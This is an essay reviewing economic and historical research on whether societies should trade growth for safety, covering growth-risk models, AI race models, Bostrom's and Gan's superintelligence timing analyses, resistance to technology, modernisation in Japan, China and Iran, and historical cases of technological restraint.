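Whether people would accept a risk of collapse for faster growth depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. New Things Under the Sun, a survey of economic research by Matt Clancy, describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises annual growth from 2 to 10 percent but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. If doubling people's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction.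 If wellbeing has a ceiling, the best plan is to stop after four or five years, when the chance of extinction is about 4 percent.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, long-term survival is possible only if there is such a ceiling. In that case, the yearly risk rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough to make large sacrifices for safety. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. Faster growth gets people past the peak sooner, and the prospect of a better future gives them more reason to protect themselves now.

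The benefit in their worked example is modest. The chosen numbers put the present risk at 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival at about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology avoids a decade of risk and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the risk during the same decade without changing growth would achieve about half as much, and seems much easier than making ten years of progress overnight.

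### The assumptions behind the case for growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample to their main result, which assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together, or that governments respond well to whatever doesn't. Suppose that the dangers grow with technology, while the policies and tools that protect people improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology moves. A large enough acceleration can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. Yudkowsky's worry about safety research that has to be done in sequence applies to this kind of world.

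They acknowledge that a serious and lasting failure of policy could reverse the result. Clancy reports some evidence that richer societies pay more for safety. The share of American patents that cover drugs and medical devices has risen from about 2 percent to more than 10 percent. The yearly cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules grew from almost nothing in 1970 to about $1 trillion in 2018. But most of this spending protects the people who pay for it. The model has a single decision-maker for the whole world, so it leaves out each country's temptation to let others pay to prevent a worldwide catastrophe.

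The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version, in which risk depended on consumption. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, he thought the most worrying risks come from technology itself and that spending more on safety might not control them. The 2024 version answers the first point by making risk depend on technology, but it does not settle the second. If safety measures were too weak (β no larger than α), people in the model could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

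The revised version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the rate of growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growth could still be too fast, because faster growth increases transition risk if the danger of experimenting rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter that urges executives to respond to danger by accelerating, quotes the passage from the revision that explains this.

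Suppose that existing technology carries a 0.1 percent risk of collapse each year. Developing new technology at today's speed adds 0.025 percentage points a year, and this added risk quadruples whenever the speed doubles. A year's progress at today's speed therefore carries a total risk of 0.125 percent. Making the same progress at double the speed carries a risk of 0.1 percent, the minimum, and at four times the speed the risk is 0.125 percent again. But if development adds 0.4 percentage points a year at today's speed, the safest speed is half of today's. Both cases are consistent with the claim that the best rate of growth is positive, and nobody has measured the risks well enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

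### How long is it worth waiting?

A delay is most useful when people can make the next step safer in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs this benefit against the harm of waiting, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy even with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

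When people can also choose to wait, each year of safety work reduces the danger, but about one person in 40 dies during that year. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting is better than launching until the danger is down to about 19 percent, which takes around nine years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shortest when safety work is either very fast, because the danger soon disappears, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

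These results depend heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and notes that earlier work that included them could justify very long delays. A government that cares about its society's survival, not just the lifespans of its present citizens, would accept much less risk.

The productivity of safety work is also the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models an AI company as its systems go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at almost everything. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if the company uses the time to learn how to make its systems safer.

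In Gan's scenario the company would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A better plan is to put all its computing power into safety research first and then follow the same full-speed programme. Computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late can match the original pace of development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. The company's customers lose about 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

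Gan took the 75 percent and many of the other inputs from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan limits the delay to 12 months, roughly the time the group thought a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the company has to exceed either the ceiling or the 12-month limit.

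## Adapting fast in conflict and staying stable at home

The growth models treat a society's yearly chance of collapse as given, but fast change can raise that chance. A country that fears invasion may want railways, factories and a modern army within a few years. These make some people rich and put others out of work, and shift power from landowners to industrialists or from the provinces to the capital. If the losers are powerful enough, they may bring down the government before it can use its new strength. But a government that moves slowly to keep the peace at home may be too weak to resist a foreign enemy.

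### Growth and disorder

In the early 1960s, many American officials expected poor countries to become more peaceful as they grew richer. This belief supported large ambitions for foreign aid, and the economist Mancur Olson challenged it in a widely read and much criticised article (The American Interest, 2006). *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (Olson, 1963) argued that fast growth weakens people's ties to their class, village and family. The newly rich want political influence to match their wealth, and people whose skills have lost their value resent the change.

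Average income can also rise while most people get poorer. Suppose ten people earn 10 each, and a new machine raises two of their incomes to 30 and cuts the other eight to 8. Total income rises from 100 to 124, but eight of the ten are worse off. Olson thought that rapid economic decline was destabilising too, and that a country might be stable once it was rich even if getting there was dangerous. He also recognised how hard it would be to prove that rapid growth causes unrest. Even if unrest accompanied every period of rapid growth, something else happening at the time could have caused it.

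The political scientist Samuel Huntington put more weight on institutions. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), he argued that education, city life and newspapers raise people's expectations faster than the economy can meet them. If frustrated people can't improve their lives by changing jobs or moving, they turn to politics. Disorder follows if parties, legislatures and civil services are too weak to absorb their demands. This creates a dilemma for a reforming monarch, who must concentrate power to push changes through but then has no place in government for the new groups those changes create.

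Later evidence counts against the simplest version of Olson's claim. China's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978, and the Communist Party stayed in power. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) used rainfall to isolate changes in growth in 41 African countries, and found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by about half. But a bad harvest is very different from decades of industrialisation, and Olson also expected sudden decline to cause instability.

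The narrower claim that particular technologies cause unrest has better support. In 1830 English farm labourers rioted and smashed threshing machines, which took away their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements to trace the machines and found that riots were much more common in parishes with threshing machines. The effect was weaker where workers could find other jobs.

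Huntington's emphasis on institutions has also held up fairly well. Jack Goldstone and colleagues (2010) built a model that identified most outbreaks of serious political instability two years ahead, and regime type was its strongest predictor. Partial democracies with bitter factional divisions were the most likely to become unstable. But none of the model's four variables measured how quickly a society was changing, so it supports Huntington's point about weak institutions more than his point about the gap between institutions and social change.

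### How losers block new techniques

People who expect to lose from a technology sometimes resist it before it arrives. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, observes that they mostly resist outside the market, through laws, licences, strikes and sabotage. In 1551 the English government banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing cloth, and Parliament didn't repeal the law until 1809.

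Mokyr expects resistance to succeed when the losers have a lot at stake, are concentrated enough to organise, and have the sympathy of the authorities. British handloom weavers stood to lose as much as anyone, but their riots failed to slow the power loom. The farm labourers of 1830 did slow the spread of threshing machines. Britain had plenty of resistance too, and Mokyr thinks its advantage during the industrial revolution was that its government consistently sided with the innovators.

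Existing producers can also use safety as an excuse. Refrigerated railway cars threatened some American meat businesses in the 1880s, and Mokyr reports that the industry pushed for the meat inspection laws of 1890 and 1891 to protect itself. Inspection can benefit consumers even when its supporters have selfish motives, which makes it hard to tell careful governance from protectionism.

*Innovation and Its Enemies* (Mokyr, 1996) is more sympathetic to resistance. It compares technology with living things, where most mutations are harmful and a species that changed too readily would fall into chaos. It also points out that opponents of a new technology may want a different new one rather than the old one. If the market would choose one new technique and the public would prefer another, political pressure changes the direction of progress without necessarily stopping it, which is close to what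 advocates of differential technological development want.

### Measuring the effect of lobbies

Lobbyists seldom leave good records, so Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, looked for the effects of lobbying indirectly. They used data on 20 technologies in 23 leading industrial economies over about two centuries, and grouped the technologies by how much better each was than what it replaced.

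The telegraph cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. Couriers had little reason to pay for protective regulations, because customers would have switched anyway. The telephone was less than three times faster than the telegraph for common tasks, so telegraph companies could hope to keep their customers if regulations made telephones expensive.

Lobbying should therefore slow the telephone more than the telegraph, particularly in countries where political favours are easy to buy, while a problem such as poverty should slow both. Comin and Hobijn compared technologies like the telephone with technologies like the telegraph across countries with different institutions, and attributed any extra delay in the first group to lobbies. They controlled for income, schooling, electricity production and each technology's normal pattern of spread.

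They expected lobbying to be easier under undemocratic governments, under military governments, where courts are ineffective, and where legislators answer to nobody else. In all four cases, technologies with a close competitor spread more slowly relative to technologies without one. The result for legislators is useful because people usually see a strong, independent legislature as a sign of good government. If good government in general explained the pattern, a stronger legislature should have helped the telephone spread faster too.

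Comin and Hobijn estimate that the effect of lobbies equals about half the observed variation in how far technologies with a close competitor had spread. The result for courts disappeared under several stricter tests. The results for democracy and military rule mostly held, but shrank by about half when the comparison used only changes within countries over time. The result for legislatures held in every test.

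In Japan, for example, the number of telephones per person had caught up with France's by the early 1930s, when the military took control of the government. Domestic manufacturers then won restrictions on foreign investment, which had been bringing in better equipment. Japan fell behind again and didn't catch up with France until 1960. It was also fighting a major war for much of this time, so shortages may explain part of the gap. Still, a militarised government in a dangerous world did not adopt every useful technology as fast as it could.

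The method shows that something slowed technologies with established competitors where favours were easy to obtain, but Comin and Hobijn never observed the favours. They also had to judge which technologies were close competitors, and they can't tell from their data whether a barrier protects a telegraph company or the public.

### Rulers who fear being replaced

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that many rulers have opposed growth because they feared losing political power. A ruler who taxes the whole economy and expects to stay in control can always take a share of the gains from new technology, and so should welcome growth even if some producers don't. But elites who lose control have no reliable way to make their successors pay them.

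In their model, a ruler can admit a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens like the extra output, but the upheaval makes the ruler easier to remove. Let μ be the ruler's advantage over rivals after a change, and let γ be how many times larger that advantage is if nothing changes. The ruler's chance of staying in power is:

with the technology: 1/2 + μ

without it: 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)

Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. The last term is there because citizens are more likely to remove a ruler who keeps them poor. Since power is worth α times as much with the technology, the ruler blocks it if the second of these chances is more than α times the first. The table shows what happens if the technology raises output by 10 percent and γ is 2.

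| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival with technology | Chance without it | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 50% | Adopt |
| 0.20 | 70% | 80% | Block |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | Adopt |

A ruler with strong rivals adopts new technology to win support, and a very secure ruler has nothing to fear from it. A ruler between these extremes is more likely to block it, because the change could remove them from power. Blocking is also more likely when power brings large rents that don't depend on technology, such as income from land worked by serfs, and less likely when the population is well educated and can make better use of new industry.

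A foreign enemy gives a ruler a reason to adopt the technology, because a richer country is harder to invade. Suppose the ruler in the middle row faces a 20 percent chance of being overthrown by an invader, and the technology would reduce it to 12 percent. Adopting is then worth 1.1 × 0.70 × 0.88, or about 0.68, while blocking is worth 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, so the ruler adopts. But the threat weakens the motive to block without removing it. If γ were 2.3 instead of 2, this ruler would block the technology however dangerous the enemy was.

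Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret nineteenth-century Europe. Landed elites in Britain, and later in Germany, were secure enough to tolerate industry. Francis I of Austria rejected a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia's rulers also feared that railways and factories would help revolutionaries, but after Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. The fears turned out to be reasonable, because industrial workers played a large part in the revolution of 1905.

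The paper calls these interpretations speculative, and the model is hard to test against them. Nobody measured how secure Francis I was, so a historian can describe any ruler who blocked railways as moderately secure. The model also assumes that every new technology is beneficial and costs nothing to adopt, so in the model a ruler who refuses one always does harm, and caution is never justified.

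### Creative insecurity

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor has a broader theory about threats and innovation. In *National innovation rates* (Taylor, 2007), he argues that researchers have found no domestic institution that consistently explains why some countries innovate more than others. For example, strong antitrust enforcement seemed to help the United States, while weak enforcement seemed to help Japan. He later listed twenty countries that had been strong democracies for at least thirty years without becoming leading innovators.

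Taylor calls his alternative "creative insecurity". Innovation produces losers, who use politics to slow it down. A foreign threat gives a country reasons to overrule them, because the country needs better weapons, or exports to pay for strategic imports. Taylor therefore expects innovation to be high where external threats outweigh domestic tensions, and low where the reverse is true.

Taylor, in *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, measures innovation with patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. He measures external threats by five levels of military confrontation, from no action through threats and displays of force to war. Between 1975 and 1995, higher levels were associated with more innovation. But no correlation on his chart exceeds 0.35, so no single level of confrontation could account for more than about 12 percent of the variation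 in innovation between countries.

He also scores countries from 1 to 5 on the balance between domestic tension and external threat. He counts strikes, inequality and a recent civil war as signs of domestic tension, and a long recent history of foreign conflict and heavy dependence on imported food and energy as signs of external threat. He highlights Finland, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which he considers highly or increasingly innovative. His book compares Israel and Taiwan with the less successful cases of Ireland and Mexico. According to a review, also titled *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), he regards these case studies as tests of whether the theory is plausible, not as proof.

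Some of the measures could produce the correlation even if the theory is wrong. An innovative economy may have fewer strikes because it creates good jobs, and a small industrial country may import food and energy because it has specialised in manufacturing. Patents also miss secret military research, which a threat should affect most directly. Canada has had little to fear from its only large neighbour, yet it was among the five most innovative countries on Taylor's chart.

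Threatened countries may also have had help. Taylor found that imports of machinery, foreign investment and students trained in the United States were closely linked to innovation. The United States gave South Korea and Taiwan aid and access to its markets partly because they faced communist enemies, so the threat may have helped them innovate by bringing them a rich ally. South Vietnam had the same ally and a worse threat, but it ceased to exist in 1975, the year Taylor's correlations begin. Taylor could reply that South Vietnam's domestic tensions were severe. Even so, a sample that includes only surviving countries will make danger look more helpful than it is.

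Aum and Wang (2024), in *Insecurity and Ambition*, tested the theory on China using research spending and government policy instead of patents, with mixed results. According to Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?*, China pushed harder for innovation when external threats outweighed internal ones, but also when external threats faded. Aum and Wang proposed a second motive, "creative ambition", which is the pursuit of greater power and influence. This makes the theory fit China better but harder to disprove, because ambition can now explain innovation by a government that feels safe.

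### Japan, China and Iran

Japan, China and Iran all tried to modernise quickly, and only Japan's new government survived the attempt. The Meiji government, which ruled in the emperor's name after the shogunate fell in 1868, abolished the regional lords' domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. By 1876 it had ended the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the warrior class from which most of its leaders came.

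The Meiji government compensated many of those who lost out from its reforms. The lords got a tenth of their domains' former revenue as personal income, and the central government took over their debts. Samurai received government bonds, which they could use as capital to found banks. Many also found work as officials, teachers, policemen or army officers. The payments were smaller than the stipends they replaced, and inflation soon reduced the value of the bonds. In 1877 thousands of samurai joined a rebellion in the south-west, and the new conscript army took most of the year to defeat them. The government had also cut the land tax that January after peasant revolts.

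Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise how carefully Japan's leaders protected their own position. The leaders worked closely with a few wealthy industrial families, who were unlikely to challenge them, and in 1889 they adopted a constitution on the Prussian model. It created an elected chamber, for which only about 1 percent of the population could vote at first, and reserved the upper house largely for the elite.

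China's Qing dynasty had resisted railways for decades and began its most ambitious reforms in 1901, after foreign armies had occupied Beijing. It founded modern schools, trained new armies and allowed elected provincial assemblies. It had to raise taxes to pay for these reforms and for a huge indemnity to the foreign powers. In 1905 it abolished the civil service examinations, which had been the main route to high office for centuries. Men who had studied for years lost their prospects and got no compensation.

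Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia (2016) compared 262 prefectures with different quotas for how many candidates could pass the first stage of the examinations. After the examinations were abolished, prefectures with larger quotas relative to their population produced more revolutionaries and were more likely to have uprisings in 1911. This is unusually direct evidence that closing a route to advancement helped destabilise a modernising state.

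The dynasty also promised a constitution but kept control of the timetable. In May 1911 it announced a cabinet of mostly Manchus, the ruling minority, including several members of the imperial family. The following day it nationalised the main railway projects and offered investors in Sichuan worse terms than investors in some other provinces. Protests spread, and the government moved troops to Sichuan from neighbouring Hubei. In October, soldiers of the new army who had stayed in Hubei mutinied. The last emperor abdicated four months later.

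Iran's case differs because no foreign enemy was forcing it to change quickly. In 1963 Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi began a programme of land reform, literacy campaigns and votes for women. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and the Shah spent the money on industry and one of the region's strongest armies. Millions of people moved to the cities, where rents and prices rose quickly. In 1975 he replaced the existing parties with a single one, and his government blamed shopkeepers and merchants for inflation and fined or jailed thousands of them. After the boom faded, merchants and clergy, who had their own money and networks, helped organise the protests that drove him out in January 1979.

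The economist Barbara Ward argued in 1964, writing about India, that modernisation based on consensus was less likely to cause a political explosion. Mokyr remarks in a footnote that the Shah's experience confirmed this. The sociologist Charles Kurzman is more sceptical of such explanations. In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), he argues that nobody could have predicted the revolution from the causes usually given for it, and that many Iranians joined once they believed enough others would. Other governments have survived similar booms and slowdowns.

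### Pace, institutions and compensation

Pace alone can't explain these outcomes. Japan's leaders abolished a ruling class in less than ten years, which was at least as disruptive as anything the Qing dynasty attempted. Institutions seem to have mattered more. When the Meiji government faced a rebellion, its army obeyed, whereas the Qing dynasty had trained new armies without securing their loyalty. The Shah's army was loyal for most of 1978, but he had left no parties or independent politicians able to negotiate with the crowds.

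Compensation probably helped too, although it did not prevent the rebellion of 1877. But losers have to believe they will be paid. In describing the work that won Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains that an elite's promise of reform is often not credible because the elite can later break it. A promise to compensate people after they have lost their power has the same weakness. Japan's bonds partly solved this problem by immediately giving holders a tradable asset and a reason to want the new government to survive, since it would be paying the interest.

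Three cases can't show how much each factor contributed. Japan was smaller than China, had an emperor whom both sides accepted, and owed no comparable indemnity when its reforms began. The Qing rulers were a conquering minority whom many Chinese nationalists wanted to remove whatever they did. Compensation may also be a sign of a capable state rather than a separate cause of stability.

Two broader studies, neither about new technology, suggest that people tolerate disruption better when institutions or compensation give them some protection from it. Dani Rodrik (1999) found that after the economic shocks of the 1970s, growth fell most in countries with deep social divisions and weak institutions for managing conflict, such as courts and democratic government. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) found that cuts in public spending in Europe between 1919 and 2008 were followed by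 more riots, demonstrations and attempted revolutions.

### Can caution hold a society together?

If careful governance reduces the risk of upheaval, it could be a competitive advantage even though it slows growth. The formula for growth with occasional collapses gives a rough estimate of how often it would need to prevent one. If an upheaval permanently reduces output by a fifth, rules that slow annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, as Aghion and colleagues estimated for French labour law, would make up for the lost growth by preventing one upheaval about every 230 years. Rules that slow growth by a full percentage point would have to prevent one about every 23 years.

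Precautions with small downsides therefore have a good chance of being worthwhile, while those with large downsides need exceptional justification. Retraining, pensions and advance notice can placate people who lose out from a new technology without keeping it out. Mokyr suggests that modern welfare and farm support partly serve this purpose, although direct compensation is rare because it is hard to identify the losers and measure what they have lost. A long ban, by contrast, gives established producers time to organise and a rule to defend.

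A government under threat can also adapt quickly in some areas and slowly in others. In the early nineteenth century, Prussia's rulers favoured industry that was useful to the army and were suspicious of most other industry. This policy gave them some of the military benefit of industrialisation with less social change, but it became harder to sustain as armies came to depend on railways, steel and educated soldiers. A government today might hurry a new air defence system while giving dockworkers ten years to adjust to automated ports.

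Starting early makes this much easier. Britain's landed elite gave up power gradually, through voting reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and kept much of its influence for decades. Russia and China put off change until they had lost wars, and then their discredited governments had to attempt many reforms at once. A cautious society that uses a quiet period to build courts, schools and a way of compensating people who lose out from change will be better able to speed up in an emergency. If it uses that time only to keep new technology out, it may eventually face a foreign threat and domestic upheaval at the same time.

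## Leads, agreements and protective technology

A cautious society has some control over the conditions it competes under. If it is ahead, it can use some of its lead to be careful. It can also try to slow its rivals, by agreement or by withholding things they need. Or it can develop technology that makes attacks harder, so that falling behind matters less.

### Spending a lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which safety costs speed. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, and its position in the race is:

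score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

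Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and e is 1. The leader's capability is 0.3 higher, which would be a lead of three months if a team could save ten months by dropping every precaution. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could win with any safety below 0.2. It would accept a chance of disaster above 80 percent, because losing is worth nothing to it. To be secure, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, because the follower can't go below 0. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

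Less hostile rivals allow more caution. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. The follower could then win only with a safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower has no reason to cut its safety further. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other. The table shows this chance, calculated from the model's formulas, when e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

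| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer to the leader, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken. Knowing rivals' progress adds to the danger because a team that can see a close rival has a strong reason to skip precautions. A team that doesn't know where it stands would gain only a small chance of winning by skipping them, and would face the extra danger even when it would have won anyway. Halving the enmity among five fully informed teams reduces the risk from 67 to 45 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

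Their finding about information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later modelled races in which a slightly slower team sometimes wins. In this later model, learning about rivals usually makes a race safer, because the benefit of finding out that a rival is far ahead or far behind tends to outweigh the harm of finding out that it is close. Secrecy is therefore a doubtful safety measure, particularly since rivals who hide their progress will find it harder to trust each other.

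A leader may also lose its lead before it can use it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. They hope this threat will deter countries from trying, but it could equally push a leader to hide its work and hurry.

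### When a race isn't worth winning

Armstrong and colleagues assume that nobody can decline to race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asks when a country should want to. Grace supposes that in an ordinary arms race, a country loses 1 unit by building weapons and takes 10 from its rival if it alone builds them. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if neither built.

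Now suppose that building might instead destroy everything, which would cost each side 10. The best choice depends on how likely that is.

| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace works out the 50 percent case, in which each side should do whatever the other does. The thresholds follow from the same payoffs, which are invented and treat extinction as no worse than defeat. If extinction were ten times as bad as defeat, the lower threshold would fall from 45 to about 8 percent. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Two governments could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether they were in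 a race, because one cared more than the other about survival.

In the middle range, a country races only because it expects its rival to, as firms do at intermediate levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reasoned similarly about the United States and China. They call the situation a trust dilemma because each side would hold back if confident that the other would too. An agreement is much easier to keep in a trust dilemma than in an arms race, where each side would still gain by cheating.

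A cautious team's safety work may also help its rivals, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. In another of Grace's examples, the rival ignores safety completely. A team that does the same has an even chance of finishing first, while a team that puts everything into safety is certain to lose. But if half the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival, the winning AI will be halfway to full safety. In this example, that is worth more to the team than an even chance of winning with an unsafe AI, so the team should put everything into safety.

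Grace says these models probably aren't very good, and uses them to show that the case for racing isn't obvious. The example also works only if the rival is willing to use someone else's safety work. A company might well ignore a method that slowed it down, though it would have little reason to refuse one that had no drawbacks.

### Technologies that people gave up

Governments have given up some powerful technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas reports that states pursued or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons known as "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage.

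Grace also gives examples of civilian technologies that people slowed down for safety or ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone has pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried the latter. Grace points out that countries with quite different cultures have adopted similar limits without an explicit agreement.

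Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that nobody built, which is a kind of survivorship bias. But his list of examples includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, which Japanese historians no longer believe happened, and he acknowledges that cost or bureaucratic infighting ended some of the other projects. Several countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had a powerful protector. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, stopped under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for their defence.

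Bans on human cloning have held so far. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Dozens of countries prohibit cloning people, although the United States has no federal ban. Nobody has produced credible evidence that a cloned person exists.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then broke it by secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

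| | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very low | High, in the Soviet view | High |
| Ease of verification | Low, since a clinic could hide its work | Low, since the treaty had no inspections | Mixed, since large data centres are visible but copied software isn't |
| Number of actors | Many laboratories | A few large state programmes | A few leading developers, with others close behind |

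The ban on biological weapons failed while the ban on cloning held, even though many more organisations could have broken the cloning ban and would have been hard to catch. The military value of biological weapons seems to be the best explanation, though two cases are very little evidence. Good verification can partly make up for high military value. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they could detect from a distance, and none of them resumed such tests. Being able to test underground also helped them keep to the ban.

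The Soviet breach also did less harm to the United States, the more cautious rival, than advocates of faster development would expect. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union went on developing them for about two decades, yet the United States lost neither its independence nor its relative power. Its nuclear weapons probably deterred a biological attack, so it could do without biological weapons of its own.

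Maas doubts that past cases of restraint offer a reliable plan for AI. Countries found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to build, offered no profitable uses along the way and had a single institution in charge. AI earns money at every stage and has many developers. He still thinks restraint is worth preparing as a backup.

### Denying rivals what they need

If rivals won't agree to slow down, a leader can try to slow them down by withholding knowledge. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded scientists to stop publishing research on nuclear fission that might help Germany. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme.

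Chips are the main AI input that governments have tried to withhold. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Four years later, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models. This comparison can't show how well the policy worked, because the gap might have been wider without any competition for chips, or much narrower without the restrictions. But it suggests that even a determined leader shouldn't count on a lead of several years.

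Another difficulty is that, in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, holding rivals back makes the race safer only if it lengthens the lead proportionally more than it raises enmity. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.2 and its rivals have an enmity of 0.5, so it can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If export controls increase its lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.75, its safety level is still 0.4.

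The leader also has to be willing to use its lead to take more time over safety, which a government intent on protecting that lead will not do. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on cooperation between the US government and AI developers. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He later signed the order without a ceremony.

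### Mountains and steppes

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to develop protective technology faster, preferably without relying on a central authority to decide what is dangerous. He contrasts open steppe, where armies can travel quickly and a strong ruler can conquer everyone within reach, with mountains, which favour defenders. He gives Switzerland as an example of a free society that benefited from its mountains. He hopes technology can make the whole world more like the mountains, with air filters and rapid vaccines against disease, secure software against hackers, and better tools for spotting false claims.

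If he is right, protective technology weakens the link between falling behind and losing. Suppose two countries spend the same share of their output on arms, and a defender has to spend 50 cents to cancel out each dollar an attacker spends. A country with half its rival's output can then just hold out. If both countries grow by 3 percent a year, it can be about 23 years behind. If better technology reduces the cost of defence to 25 cents, it can be about 47 years behind. The same improvement helps much less when growth is rapid. At 30 percent a year, it extends the safe lag from less than three years to about five.

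A country can also install air filters regardless of what its rivals do. This makes protection especially valuable against a shared collapse, such as one caused by a pandemic that started in another country's laboratory.

The main objection is that protective tools can also help attackers. A missile shield can make it safer to strike first, as Nielsen pointed out, and a vaccine can protect an army from a disease it plans to spread. Software that finds security flaws lets its owner repair or exploit them. The effect often depends on who gets the tool first, so companies can help defenders by giving them early access. Air filters and safer programming languages have far fewer offensive uses. Buterin's approach works best for such tools and gives less guidance on a technology as flexible as AI.

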